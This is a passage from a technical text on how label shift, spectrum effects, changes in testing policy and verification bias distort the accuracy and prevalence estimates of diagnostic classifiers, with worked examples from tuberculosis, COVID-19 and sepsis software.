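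The amount of bacteria can differ greatly between settings. *Diagnostic Performance of the Pluslife MiniDock MTB and Molbio MTB Ultima Assays* (2025) covers 715 outpatients in Cameroon and 382 people reached through active case finding, in which health workers look for patients instead of waiting for them to come. In both groups, 15% were positive on a sputum test, but 68% of the positive outpatients had a high or medium amount of bacteria, compared with 21% of the positive people in active case finding. If the South African detection rates applied here, a tongue swab's sensitivity would be about 74% among the outpatients and 36% in active case finding. This calculation is rough because the swab tests and the patients were different. Prevalence based on the sputum test would not have revealed the difference between the groups, although culture, a slower laboratory method, found more tuberculosis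 among the outpatients (14% against 8%).

### Medical AI by stage and setting

AI systems that read medical images have the same weakness when mild disease is hard to see. *Accuracy of deep learning-based AI models for early caries lesion detection* (2025) reports results separately for different depths of tooth decay, with high-resolution micro-CT scans as the reference standard. One model detected 9% of the earliest lesions and 47% of slightly deeper ones, with a specificity of 94% for both. Its overall sensitivity would be 36% if the earliest lesions made up 30% of all the decay, and 20% if they made up 70%. A practice that catches decay earlier because it sees its patients often could therefore conclude that the model had become much worse.

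Tuberculosis software shows a smaller difference. *PET–CT benchmarked detection and 5-year progression of asymptomatic tuberculosis* (2026) compared AI readings of chest X-rays with PET–CT, a much more sensitive scan. It measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the software gives a random ill person a higher score than a random well person. The AUC was 0.78 to 0.82 when "ill" meant having lesions consistent with tuberculosis on the scan, and 0.86 to 0.89 when "ill" included only people whose disease a sputum test eventually confirmed. These people had more lesions. Case mix can therefore change with how the disease is defined as well as with where the test is used.

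CAD4TB is a commercial program that scores chest X-rays from 0 to 100 for signs of tuberculosis. People who score above a chosen cut-off go on to have a sputum test. In *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes*, Nzimande, Murphy and colleagues (2025) compared its performance in 1,220 people who came to clinics in Lesotho and South Africa with symptoms and 5,304 people from a survey of Lesotho's general population. To detect 90% of cases, version 7 needed a cut-off of 27 in the clinics but 16 in the survey. The clinics' cut-off would have missed more than a tenth of the cases in the survey.

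Milder disease in the survey is only one plausible reason. The cut-off for 90% sensitivity also varied between X-ray machines, from 7 to 39, and the clinics and the survey used different machines. The survey contained only 154 cases, so its cut-off depends on the 15 or so with the lowest scores. And version 6 of the program needed the same cut-off, 52, in both settings. But the survey may understate the problem. It collected sputum only from people who had an abnormal X-ray or symptoms, or who refused the X-ray, so it missed cases with a normal X-ray and no symptoms.

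In the same data, people without current tuberculosis tended to score higher if they had had the disease before. To correctly clear 70% of them, version 7 needed a cut-off of 21 for people who had never had tuberculosis and 61 for those who had. Old tuberculosis often leaves scars, which can look like active disease. At the same cut-off, a clinic with many former patients would therefore get far more false alarms than one with few, even if current cases were equally common and equally severe in both.

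Moving a test to a new setting also tends to change things other than disease severity. Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026), in *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, had staff at ten Danish general practices photograph the eyes of 183 people with diabetes. The software detects red spots on the retina and bases its result on their number, so it would probably miss mild disease more often. It flagged 14 of 19 images with diabetic eye disease, a sensitivity of 74%, whereas earlier studies in primary care had typically reported at least 87%. But specialists judged almost a fifth of the photographs too poor to grade, and without those the sensitivity was 80% (12 of 15). There were too few cases to separate the effects of severity and image quality from each other or from chance.

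### Treating subtypes as classes

If label shift holds within each severity, an obvious repair is to make the severities the classes. "Ill" and "well" become "severe", "mild" and "well", and a change in case mix becomes an ordinary change in class priors, which BBSE can handle. Suppose the test from the start of this section is a classifier with three outputs, and its source data give these rates:

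| | Truly severe | Truly mild | Truly well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted severe | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Predicted mild | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Predicted well | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.95 |

If a prediction of either "severe" or "mild" counts as positive, the test still detects 95% of severe cases and 60% of mild cases, with a false positive rate of 5%. In a general practice where 3% of patients have the severe form and 7% have the mild form, it predicts "severe" for 3.85% of patients, "mild" for 7.7% and "well" for the rest. Solving the three equations gives 3% severe, 7% mild and 90% well, and so the correct total prevalence of 10%. The two-class formula with the hospital's sensitivity of 84.5% would give 8.2%.

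The deployment data still need no labels, but the source data need a severity label for every ill patient and enough patients at each severity, which can be hard to get. Only 70 of the women in Elie and Coste's screening group had precancerous changes or cancer, and dividing them by grade would leave very few in some columns. When several characteristics matter, Mulherin and Miller recommend logistic regression, which estimates each one's effect on the error rates without requiring a large sample for every combination. Every severity must also occur in the hospital's data, as BBSE requires of any class.

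The classifier must also separate the subtypes from each other and from healthy patients. If it output only "flagged" or "not flagged", 1,000 mild patients would produce 600 flags, the same number as 611 severe and 389 healthy patients. We could not tell these groups apart by any calculation from the flags, which is also why milder cases can go unnoticed in unlabeled data. More detailed outputs might not help either. For the earliest tooth decay, the caries model had an AUC of 0.56, where 0.50 is no better than guessing. It flagged 9% of those lesions and 6% of healthy surfaces. If all the decay were of this kind, an error of one percentage point in the share flagged would shift the estimated prevalence by about 33 points.

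When severity is continuous, dividing ill people into classes only reduces the problem, because the cases within a class can also become milder. Suppose that "mild" in the bell-shaped population means up to one standard deviation above the disease threshold. When the prevalence falls from 50% to 2.3%, the share of mild cases in the lower half of that range rises from 56% to 77%. Narrower classes would change less, but they would need more labeled patients and a classifier that can make finer distinctions. People without the disease may also need to be divided into classes, for instance those with and without a history of tuberculosis.

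If the classifier can't separate the subtypes, another source, such as a disease registry that covers similar practices, may still provide the case mix. Weighting the severe and mild detection rates by that mix gives the correct sensitivity for the practice, 70.5%. With this sensitivity and 11.55% of patients flagged, the two-class formula gives a prevalence of 10%.

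## A change in who gets tested: referral, triage and testing policy

A hospital can change the mix of patients its classifier is used on by changing who gets tested, even if the disease, the classifier and the town stay the same. If it used to test only patients with a cough and now tests everyone on admission, the people tested will be healthier on average, and the infected people among them will have fewer symptoms. Whether the label-shift assumption still holds depends on what determines who gets a test.

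### The selection formula

Let S = 1 mean that a person reaches the classifier, whether through a referral, a triage nurse or a public testing rule. Let q(x|y) now describe everyone who could reach it at deployment, and q(x|y, S = 1) those who do. Bayes' rule connects the two:

q(x | y, S = 1) = q(x | y) × q(S = 1 | x, y) / q(S = 1 | y)

An input becomes more common within its class if people with that input are more likely to be tested than the class as a whole, and less common if they are less likely. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (Tasche, 2022) derives a formula for this change that holds for any number of classes.

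If the chance of selection depends only on the class, the fraction equals 1 for every input, so label shift holds between the population and the people tested. Developers select this way when they draw 500 ill and 500 well cases from a collection. A clinic can hardly do so, because it would have to know who is ill before testing them.

If the chance depends on the inputs alone, the probability of each class given the input stays the same:

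q(y | x, S = 1) = q(y | x) × q(S = 1 | x, y) / q(S = 1 | x) = q(y | x)

If selection for testing depends only on the classifier's inputs, it produces covariate shift. This would happen if a clinic tested everyone with a temperature above 38 °C and temperature was one of the inputs. The label-shift assumption then fails unless all inputs within a class have the same chance of selection. Tasche also proves the converse, that selection produces covariate shift only if it is independent of the class once the inputs are known.

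Most testing rules use symptoms, which the classifier often does not receive. With u for the symptoms, the chance of selection becomes

q(S = 1 | x, y) = Σ q(S = 1 | u) q(u | x, y), summing over all symptoms u

A person's chest X-ray and infection status each give some information about whether the person coughs. The chance of selection therefore depends on both the input and the class, so in general neither label shift nor covariate shift holds. Label shift would hold only if, within each class, people with and without symptoms had the same kinds of X-rays.

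In *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) simulate a similar problem with a program that estimates a tumor's volume from a CT scan. The scan depends on both the tumor and the dose of contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue easier to see. Discarding noisy scans does not change the relation between scan and volume. But if patients who received a low dose rarely enter the source data, the same scan indicates a smaller tumor there than in the clinic.

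Error rates measured on the source data still apply in deployment if the same rule selected patients for both, but they may not if the rule changes. A classifier validated and used only on symptomatic patients, for example, has the right confusion matrix, although its prevalence estimate describes those patients and not the general population.

### Testing people with symptoms, then testing everyone

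Take a town of 20,000 people where 5% have an infection. Of the infected, 60% have symptoms, and of the uninfected, 10% do. The classifier's error rates depend on whether a person has symptoms:

| | People | Share flagged | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected, with symptoms | 600 | 90% | 540 |
| Infected, without symptoms | 400 | 60% | 240 |
| Uninfected, with symptoms | 1,900 | 15% | 285 |
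| Uninfected, without symptoms | 17,100 | 3% | 513 |

The town can test only people with symptoms or test everyone. The last row below gives the two-class formula's result for each policy, using that policy's flagged share and the error rates measured under the other policy.

| | Symptoms only | Everyone |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 2,500 | 20,000 |
| True prevalence among them | 24% | 5% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.78 |
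| False positive rate | 0.15 | 0.042 |
| Share flagged | 33% | 7.9% |
| Estimated prevalence | 39% | −9.5% |

If the developers measured the error rates on symptomatic people and the town then starts testing everyone, the formula gives a prevalence of (0.0789 − 0.15)/(0.90 − 0.15), or −9.5%. Prevalence can't be negative, so the failure is obvious. If the rates instead come from universal testing and the town then restricts tests to people with symptoms, the formula gives (0.33 − 0.042)/(0.78 − 0.042), or 39%, when the true figure is 24%. An official who expects many infections among people with symptoms would have no reason to doubt 39%.

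The negative estimate is also partly luck. Suppose the town keeps testing everyone with symptoms but tests only one in ten of the others. Prevalence among the people tested is then 15%, and the classifier flags 21% of them. The rates from symptomatic testing give an estimate of 8%, which is about half the true value but still a possible prevalence. If the policy changed gradually, the estimate could therefore be wrong but believable for a long time before it turned negative.

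Recording symptoms would solve the problem in this town. Among people without symptoms, the classifier flags 4.3%, and the formula gives a prevalence of 2.3% when it uses that group's own true-positive and false-positive rates (0.60 and 0.03). Among people with symptoms, it gives 24%. Averaging the two estimates, weighted by the number of people tested in each group, gives the correct 5%. This requires source data that include people without symptoms, which are missing if only people with symptoms were tested. It also treats symptoms as a recorded feature that shifts together with the class, which is a simple case of sparse joint shift.

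### COVID-19 testing rules

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments published rules on who could be tested. *Coronavirus Disease Case Definitions, Diagnostic Testing Criteria, and Surveillance in 25 Countries* found that nine countries required symptoms for a test, eight required exposure to a known or probable case but not symptoms, and eight had no symptom requirement at all.

One hospital's figures are close to the imaginary town's. *Universal screening for the SARS-CoV-2 virus on hospital admission* describes a 1,000-bed academic center that began testing every admitted patient on 27 April 2020. Over three weeks, 67 of 420 patients with symptoms tested positive (16%), compared with 12 of 1,335 without (0.9%). Overall, 4.5% of tests were positive. If the hospital had tested only patients with symptoms, it would have reported 16% from the same admissions and missed 12 of the 79 infections.

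The gap between the people tested and the whole population can be much larger. *Estimating population infection rates from non-random testing data* (Benatia, Godefroy and Lewis, 2024) estimates it for US states in early April 2020, when tests were scarce. In New York, 42.5% of tests on 7 April were positive, but the estimated infection rate in the population was 7.5%. Converted to odds, these figures imply that an infected New Yorker was about nine times as likely to get a test as an uninfected one, compared with six times in the imaginary town. Positivity was also a poor guide to which states had higher infection rates. It was 30% in Texas and 28% in Massachusetts, while the estimated infection rates were 0.9% and 3.9%.

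Benatia and colleagues use how a state's positivity changes when it runs more or fewer tests than the day before. Infections in the population can barely change overnight, so if positivity falls on days with more tests, the additional people tested are probably less likely to be infected. The model then extrapolates to a day on which the whole state gets tested. This is far outside the range of the data, since even New York had found infections in only 0.7% of its population. The 95% interval for New York runs from 3.3% to 17.1%, and they warn that allowing for uncertainty about the model itself would widen it.

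Until 30 March 2021, contacts of a confirmed case in England could generally get a PCR test (the standard laboratory test for SARS-CoV-2) only if they had symptoms or had tested positive on a rapid test. From then on, any contact could have one. Nonnenmacher, Dandamudi and colleagues linked 2.1 million contacts to their test results in *PCR testing of traced contacts for SARS-CoV-2 in England* (2023). In January and early February, about 20–30% of the contacts who took a test had no symptoms, compared with 62–72% after the change. Positivity stayed above 60% among those with symptoms, and from April onwards it was 15–20% among those without.

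These figures allow a rough estimate of the effect of the changed mix alone. Suppose 65% of tested contacts with symptoms are infected and 18% of those without. If the share without symptoms rises from 25% to 67%, overall positivity falls from 53% to 34%, although nobody's risk has changed. The share of infected contacts who have no symptoms rises from 8% to 36%, so the distribution of inputs within the "infected" class changes too.

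How much this matters for a test's error rates depends on how well the test detects infections without symptoms. *Rapid antigen-based and rapid molecular tests for the detection of SARS-CoV-2* pooled studies of antigen tests and found a sensitivity of 77% in people with symptoms and 55% in people without, though the intervals around these figures overlap. In *Head-to-head comparison of the accuracy of saliva and nasal rapid antigen SARS-CoV-2*, a nasal self-test detected 117 of 149 infections with symptoms (78.5%) but only 7 of 31 without (22.6%). Infected participants without symptoms carried less virus on average, which is a spectrum effect. With England's changing mix of contacts, an antigen test's overall sensitivity would fall from 75% to 69% at the pooled rates, and from 74% to 58% at the self-test's rates.

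The new guidance does not explain all of the change in England. The share of contacts without symptoms had already reached 40–50% in late February and March. Schools reopened in March, vaccination was under way, and the Delta variant became dominant around the end of May. Each of these could have changed both who sought a test and who was infected.

Testing rules can also affect what a classifier learns during training. For *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) collected recordings of speech and coughs from 67,842 people in England. Some participants came from the national testing service, which mostly tested people because they had reported symptoms, and others from a random survey of the population. The correlation between infection and symptoms was 0.66 among the participants, but would have been 0.15 in a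 random sample of a population with 2% prevalence.

The best classifier had an AUC of 0.85 on randomly held-out participants, but only 0.62 when the researchers compared infected and uninfected people of the same age and gender with the same symptoms. The classifier had apparently learned to detect symptoms in the audio, and the enrolment process had made symptoms unusually strongly correlated with infection. Testing on held-out participants could not reveal this because they had enrolled in the same way. On a test set resampled to resemble the general population, the AUC was 0.73, slightly below the 0.76 of a model that used only reported symptoms and personal characteristics.

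### Clinical software with a new intake

The same difficulty arises with software for reading X-rays. *Accuracy of digital chest x-ray analysis with artificial intelligence software* tested qXR, a commercial program that screens for tuberculosis, on patients admitted to a hospital in Lima. Among 387 patients with a cough or risk factors for tuberculosis, it flagged 59 of the 65 who had the disease but cleared only 103 of the 322 without it, a specificity of 32%. Among 191 patients who reported neither a cough nor risk factors, its specificity was above 90%.

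These real data show the same problem as the town's two policies, with larger errors. The program flagged 72% of the patients with a cough or risk factors. If the hospital had used the other patients' false positive rate of 10% and a sensitivity of 91%, the formula would have given a prevalence of 76%, but the prevalence measured by laboratory culture was 17%. Applying the error rates of patients with a cough or risk factors to the others would have given an estimate below −200%. The sensitivity in patients without a cough or risk factors is unknown, because only one of them tested positive for tuberculosis.

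Patients without symptoms matter when a program moves from triage to screening. *Diagnosing asymptomatic tuberculosis* describes a mobile screening program in Nigeria in which 115 of 174 people with confirmed tuberculosis had no chronic cough. Testing only people with a chronic cough would have missed two thirds of the cases. In a pooled analysis of five South African studies, the CAD4TB software had an AUC of 0.85 in people with symptoms and 0.79 in people without.

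The patients a hospital admits can also change without a new testing rule. The Epic Sepsis Model monitors patients' records and warns staff of possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The University of Michigan Hospital switched off the model's alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes the "spurious alerting" to a change in the patients, which altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

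Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts at Michigan and elsewhere. Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the model flagged 953 of 10,159 patients per day, or 9%. Three weeks after it, the model flagged 1,363 of 6,634, or 21%. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so they had fewer of the healthier patients, but this explains only part of the rise. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to 14%. The remaining patients must also have been sicker or have had different illnesses.

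Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so it isn't clear how many of the new alerts were false. Both changes would tend to raise the false positive rate, because cancelling operations removes people without sepsis who seldom trigger alerts, and the pandemic adds people with fever from a viral illness. A prevalence estimate based on the old error rates would count the extra false alarms as sepsis.

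### Who gets a confirmed diagnosis

After the classifier gives its result, a separate rule determines who gets a definitive test, such as a biopsy or a sputum culture. If a hospital changes only this rule, the same patients arrive and get the same scores, and the classifier's true error rates don't change, but its measured sensitivity can change considerably.

Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues (2010), in *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased*, model a cancer screening trial in which everyone with a positive result has a biopsy. People with a negative result count as healthy unless they happen to have a procedure that reveals a cancer. If v is the share of missed cancers that come to light this way, then

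measured sensitivity = sensitivity / (sensitivity + v × (1 − sensitivity))

In their example, true sensitivity is 86%, prevalence is 1% and v = 10%, so 1,000 of 100,000 women have cancer. The test finds 860 of these cancers and misses 140, of which 14 later come to light. The measured sensitivity is therefore 860/874, or 98%. Measured specificity hardly changes, because the 126 undiscovered cancers are few compared with the 99,000 healthy women.

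If the hospital followed up more people with negative results and v rose to 50%, measured sensitivity would fall to 92%. Someone watching only that number might conclude that the classifier had deteriorated, although it would be detecting the same cancers.

The prevalence estimate has the same problem. With an actual false positive rate of 24%, the test flags 24.6% of the women. If the developers use the error rates measured at v = 10%, the formula gives a prevalence of 0.87%. That is the share of women who would be diagnosed under the trial's rule, and it leaves out undiscovered cancers. So even if the confirmation rule stays the same, the formula estimates only diagnosed disease, and changing the rule changes which cases count as diagnosed.

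Sometimes the classifier itself determines who gets a confirmatory test. *Optimizing implementation of artificial intelligence-informed digital X-ray screening for tuberculosis* describes a Ugandan programme that screened 15,375 people with qXR and offered a sputum test to those who scored above a cut-off. The programme lowered the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.2 and then to 0.1. Of the 1,748 people with valid sputum results, 157 were positive. While the cut-off was 0.5, the programme could not find cases that scored below it, so measured sensitivity at that cut-off would have been 100% however many cases it missed. Lowering the cut-off revealed some of the missed cases.

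People who scored below 0.1 still had no sputum test. The main analysis assumes that all of them would have tested negative, and a further analysis assumes a prevalence of 0.1% or 0.5% instead. As an illustration, if 12,000 people scored that low, a prevalence of 0.5% would add 60 missed cases to the 157 confirmed ones, and sensitivity at a cut-off of 0.1 would be 72% instead of 100%.

This is a common weakness of the evidence on tuberculosis software. According to *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, most studies either tested people with symptoms or collected sputum from people without symptoms only if their X-ray suggested tuberculosis. Repeat testing can have a similar effect. In the Nigerian programme, staff followed up people who had a negative first sputum test and a CAD4TB score of at least 80, and found 11 more cases. All 11 necessarily had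 high scores, so adding them would make the software look more sensitive.

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) calls missing outcomes of this kind "selective labels" and notes that they can make the relation between inputs and outcomes appear to change when it has not. A correction is possible if the decision to confirm depends only on recorded information. In the cancer example, if a random 10% of women with negative results had a definitive examination, counting each examined woman ten times would give 860 detected and 140 missed cancers, and the correct sensitivity of 86%. In practice the correction would be unstable, because it would depend on a few missed cancers. It also fails completely for people with no chance of a definitive test, like the low scorers in Uganda.

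Changes in diagnostic codes can have the same effect as changes in follow-up. The *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* cites a study of US hospitals before and after the federal insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid introduced new codes and payment categories for sepsis. Recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, while the reported mortality of these patients fell. The most likely reason is that hospitals began to apply the label to milder cases. For a classifier trained on the codes, the meaning of the class "sepsis" would have changed even if hospitals had kept seeing the same kinds of patients.

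### Records that show a change without labels

Administrative records can often distinguish a new intake from a new confirmation rule, and most of them are available long before any diagnosis.

| Record | If the intake changes | If only the confirmation rule changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the test, referral source, symptoms | Proportions usually change | Proportions stay the same |
| Number of people tested and their scores | Usually change | Stay the same |
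| Share of unflagged people who get a definitive test | Stays the same for similar patients | Usually changes |
| Official dates | New eligibility rule | New cut-off for follow-up, new diagnostic codes |

The reason for the test is probably the most useful entry, because it separates people added by a policy change from those who would have come anyway. *Challenges in the case-based surveillance of infectious diseases* shows that overall positivity depends on how often people with and without symptoms get tested, but positivity within each group does not. If overall positivity falls while positivity in both groups is steady, the mix of people tested has changed. Comparing positivity requires test results for only some patients, and the mix can be measured without any results.

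The referral route can affect who gets tested even when the formal rule is clear. From 1 December 2020, Amsterdam allowed people without symptoms to get a COVID-19 test if they were known contacts. *Self-reported symptoms as predictors of SARS-CoV-2 infection in the general population* explains that they had to book by telephone, while people with symptoms could use a website. This may have discouraged some contacts, so relying on the eligibility date alone could overstate how much the intake had changed. In England, the mix of contacts had begun to change before the eligibility date. Some changes have no official date. For instance, people with few or no symptoms may start asking for tests after a celebrity announces a diagnosis.

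Hospitals can also monitor admission sources and the number of laboratory tests that doctors order. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) simulated the deployment of a model that predicts death in hospital, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Its monitor compares the model's outputs on source data with its outputs on new patients and needs no labels. The monitor detected shifts for patients from nursing homes and for those transferred from other acute care hospitals. It also detected a shift when one hospital changed how many BNP tests (for heart failure) and D-dimer tests (for blood clots) it ordered. For patients with respiratory disease, the model's AUC fell by 0.12 after these changes. Switching to a more sensitive version of a third blood test produced no detectable shift.

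This kind of monitor can raise an alarm, but it doesn't identify the cause. In Toronto, some alarms coincided with a change in the share of patients who died, so the outcome's frequency may have changed along with the inputs. Admission records and order counts would help staff investigate if someone keeps them in a comparable form. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that hospital committees track patients' characteristics and that doctors report any patients who differ from those they usually see.

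Even good records can be ambiguous, because an outbreak changes them too. If the town in the example tests everyone and its prevalence doubles from 5% to 10%, the share of tested people with symptoms rises from 12.5% to 15%, although the intake rule is the same and label shift holds. A switch to testing only people with symptoms would raise that share to 100%, too large a rise for an outbreak to explain. But a rise of two or three percentage points could come from more infections or from slightly stricter triage, and only stricter triage would make the old error rates wrong.

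## How far a prevalence estimate moves when sensitivity or specificity has changed

Stricter triage, milder disease or a different group of healthy people can all make the source error rates wrong at deployment. The two-class formula determines how much this matters for the prevalence estimate. Write a for the sensitivity in the source data and b for the false positive rate, a′ and b′ for the same rates at deployment, and π for the true prevalence there. The classifier then flags

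share flagged = π a′ + (1 − π) b′

The formula subtracts b from this share and divides by a − b. It would return exactly π if the share flagged were π a + (1 − π) b, so the error is the difference between these two shares, divided by a − b:

estimate − π = [π (a′ − a) + (1 − π)(b′ − b)] / (a − b)

Take the classifier from the first section, with a source sensitivity of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05.

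| Rates at deployment | Estimate when the truth is 10% | Estimate when the truth is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10.0% | 1.0% |
| False positive rate rises to 0.08 | 13.2% | 4.5% |
| Sensitivity falls to 0.70 | 7.6% | 0.8% |
| Both | 10.8% | 4.3% |

When a condition is rare, a change in specificity moves the prevalence estimate much more than an equal change in sensitivity, because most of the people tested are well. At a prevalence of 1%, the effect is 99 times as large, so a rise of three points in the false positive rate moves the estimate more than a fall of twenty points in sensitivity. Even if the classifier missed every ill person, the estimate would fall by only 1.1 points.

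The two errors also distort trends differently. With the lower sensitivity, the estimate is always 76% of the true prevalence, so a tenfold increase still looks tenfold. With the higher false positive rate, the estimate is 3.5% even when nobody is ill, and a rise in true prevalence from 1% to 10% moves it from 4.5% to 13.2%. The increase in percentage points is nearly right, but prevalence appears to have only about tripled.

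Whether the errors cancel depends on why the rates changed. They nearly cancelled in the general practitioner's example, where sensitivity was lower than in the hospital and the false positive rate was higher. But when a test moves to a setting with less disease, both rates tend to fall, and both falls lower the estimate. Based on Murad and colleagues' averages, a source sensitivity and specificity of 85% and 81% could become 80% and 90%. If the formula still used the source values, it would estimate a true prevalence of 10% as about −3%.

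Dividing by a − b magnifies this bias just as it magnifies sampling error. For the weak classifier with rates of 0.60 and 0.50, the same three-point rise in the false positive rate would produce an estimate of 37% when the true prevalence is 10%. A stricter threshold can sometimes reduce the bias for a rare disease, even though it lowers sensitivity. If it gives rates of 0.60 and 0.01, and the false positive rate again rises by 60%, to 0.016, the estimate is too high by 0.9 points instead of 3.2. This advantage disappears if the additional false positives have very high scores.

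### More than two classes

With several classes, let C be the source confusion matrix, C′ the matrix at deployment, and π the vector of true priors. The prediction rates are C′π, and BBSE multiplies them by C⁻¹. Subtracting the true priors gives

estimate − π = C⁻¹ (C′ − C) π

Inverting the confusion matrix can spread an error to classes whose predictions have not changed. Suppose the earlier three-output classifier is used in a practice with 3% severe cases, 7% mild cases and 90% well patients, and it now predicts "mild" for 7% of well patients instead of 4%. BBSE then estimates 2.3% severe, 13.1% mild and 84.6% well. The severe estimate is too low, although the classifier's predictions for severe patients have not changed. BBSE attributes some "severe" predictions to mild patients, so when it overestimates the mild class, it attributes too few of them to severe patients.

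A single number limits how large the total error can become:

length of the error ≤ length of (C′ − C)π / σ

Length here means the square root of the sum of squares, and σ is the smallest singular value of C, which is the smallest factor by which multiplying by C can scale a vector's length. For this classifier σ is 0.39, so the error can be at most 0.099, and the actual error is 0.082. For the two-class example σ is 0.846, almost the same as a − b. Developers can calculate σ from the source data to measure how vulnerable the estimate is to a change in error rates, but they can't use it to predict whether the rates will change.

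### Bias and sampling error

This bias does not depend on the number of cases. Sampling error does. Lipton and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant, the squared error in BBSE's importance weights is with high probability at most

(1/σ²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + k log N / N)

for n labeled source cases, N unlabeled deployment cases and k classes. Here w is the vector of true weights, and σ comes from the matrix of joint rates instead of conditional ones. Both terms shrink to zero as the samples grow, but the theorem requires exact label shift. If that fails, the bias remains however large n and N become. A better classifier reduces both kinds of error by raising σ, provided that its error rates are equally stable.

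The table shows a typical 95% interval from the two-class formula when the false positive rate has risen to 0.08, the true prevalence is 10%, and the developers know the source rates exactly.

| Unlabeled cases | Typical interval |
|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7% to 21.7% |
| 1,000 | 10.5% to 15.9% |
| 10,000 | 12.3% to 14.0% |
| 100,000 | 12.9% to 13.4% |

The interval from 100 cases contains the true prevalence but is too wide to be very useful, while the interval from 100,000 cases is narrow and misses it. The bias exceeds the standard error from about 190 cases onward, so in a hospital that tests thousands of people, a modest change in specificity can easily cause more error than chance. Labeling more source cases wouldn't help either, because it would only measure the old sensitivity and specificity more precisely.

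### When no mixture of the source classes fits

The best-known maximum-likelihood alternative to BBSE is the expectation-maximization (EM) procedure in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002). The procedure starts with the source priors. It adjusts each case's class probabilities to the current priors, averages the adjusted probabilities to get new priors, and repeats both steps until the priors stop changing.

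What this procedure converges to became clearer when du Plessis and Sugiyama (2012), in *Semi-Supervised Learning of Class Balance under Class-Prior Change by Distribution Matching*, rewrote it as a matching problem. Mix the source classes in proportions θ, which gives the input distribution

q_θ(x) = Σ θ_y p(x|y), summing over all classes y

EM finds the proportions that minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual deployment distribution q(x) and this mixture, q_θ(x). The divergence is the average of log[q(x)/q_θ(x)] over deployment cases, and it is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The minimization problem is convex, so EM cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

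Under label shift, the mixture with the true priors fits perfectly. If no mixture fits perfectly, EM still converges, but to the closest mixture, as maximum likelihood generally does when its model is wrong (lecture notes from Stanford contain a derivation of the general result). The proportions in that mixture need not equal the true prevalence.

Two estimators can then give different estimates because they make different trade-offs. Suppose a classifier gives low, medium and high scores, and the true prevalence is 10%. In both scenarios below, the share of well people with a medium or high score rises from 5% to 8%, while the distribution of scores among ill people stays the same.

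| Score | Ill | Well, source | Well, scenario A | Well, scenario B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.920 |
| Medium | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.049 |
| High | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.031 |

| Estimator | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Two-class formula, flagging medium and high scores | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| Two-class formula, flagging only high scores | 10.0% | 13.2% |
| EM on all three scores | 12.1% | 13.2% |

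In scenario A, medium scores are now too common for any mixture to fit both them and the other scores. The three estimators treat the excess differently, and only the one that ignores medium scores gives the right prevalence. In scenario B, well people's scores are now distributed like those of a group in which 3.5% are ill, so a mixture fits perfectly and all three estimators give the same wrong prevalence.

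*Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (Tasche, 2017) suggests that significantly different results from different classifiers could mean that the label-shift assumption is wrong, but the paper's own calculations show how limited this warning is. Its source data have one feature with a bell-shaped distribution in each class. Tasche changes both distributions in two ways and computes the estimates for unlimited data. In the first, the ratio of the two class densities stays the same at every value of the feature. EM is then exactly right even though label shift is false, while the two-class formula estimates a true 90% at 87.6%. In the second, that ratio changes to its square root, and the formula estimates a true 10% at 21.9% and EM at 20.2%. For a true 30%, they give 35.5% and 35.0%, so they differ by only half a point even though both are about five points too high.

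EM and the two-class formula can also disagree when label shift holds. Garg and colleagues analyze an example in which EM is wrong only because the classifier is badly calibrated, and the error grows with both the miscalibration and the change in priors. Suppose half the source cases are ill, and the classifier labels 80% of each class correctly but always reports 95% confidence. If the prevalence drops to 10%, EM estimates 23%, while the two-class formula gives the correct 10%.

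If the classifier is well calibrated and the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the gap is therefore evidence that no mixture of the source classes fits. That is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't identify the better estimate. Agreement between the estimates doesn't show that the label-shift assumption holds. EM also never returns a negative prevalence, so it lacks a warning sign that the simple formula can give. When the imaginary town's flagged share produced an estimate of −9.5%, EM on the same yes-or-no predictions would have returned 0%, which a health official might believe.

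### Guarantees for approximate label shift

Since label shift is rarely exact, it would help to have a guarantee that small violations cause only small errors. Lecestre proves one for maximum likelihood with a finite number of cases. It assumes that the N deployment cases are independent and that the k class distributions are linearly independent. With probability at least 1 − e^(−ξ), for any positive ξ,

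c × (sum of absolute errors in the priors)² ≤ h² + [k log(N/k) + ξ] / N

The Hellinger distance h runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For each class, it compares the distribution the method uses with the true one at deployment, and the bound uses the largest of these distances. The constant c is smaller when the classes are harder to distinguish. Lecestre treats h as the error from estimating the class distributions, but the inequality also holds when the classes have changed. More data reduces the last term, which is sampling error, but does not reduce h².

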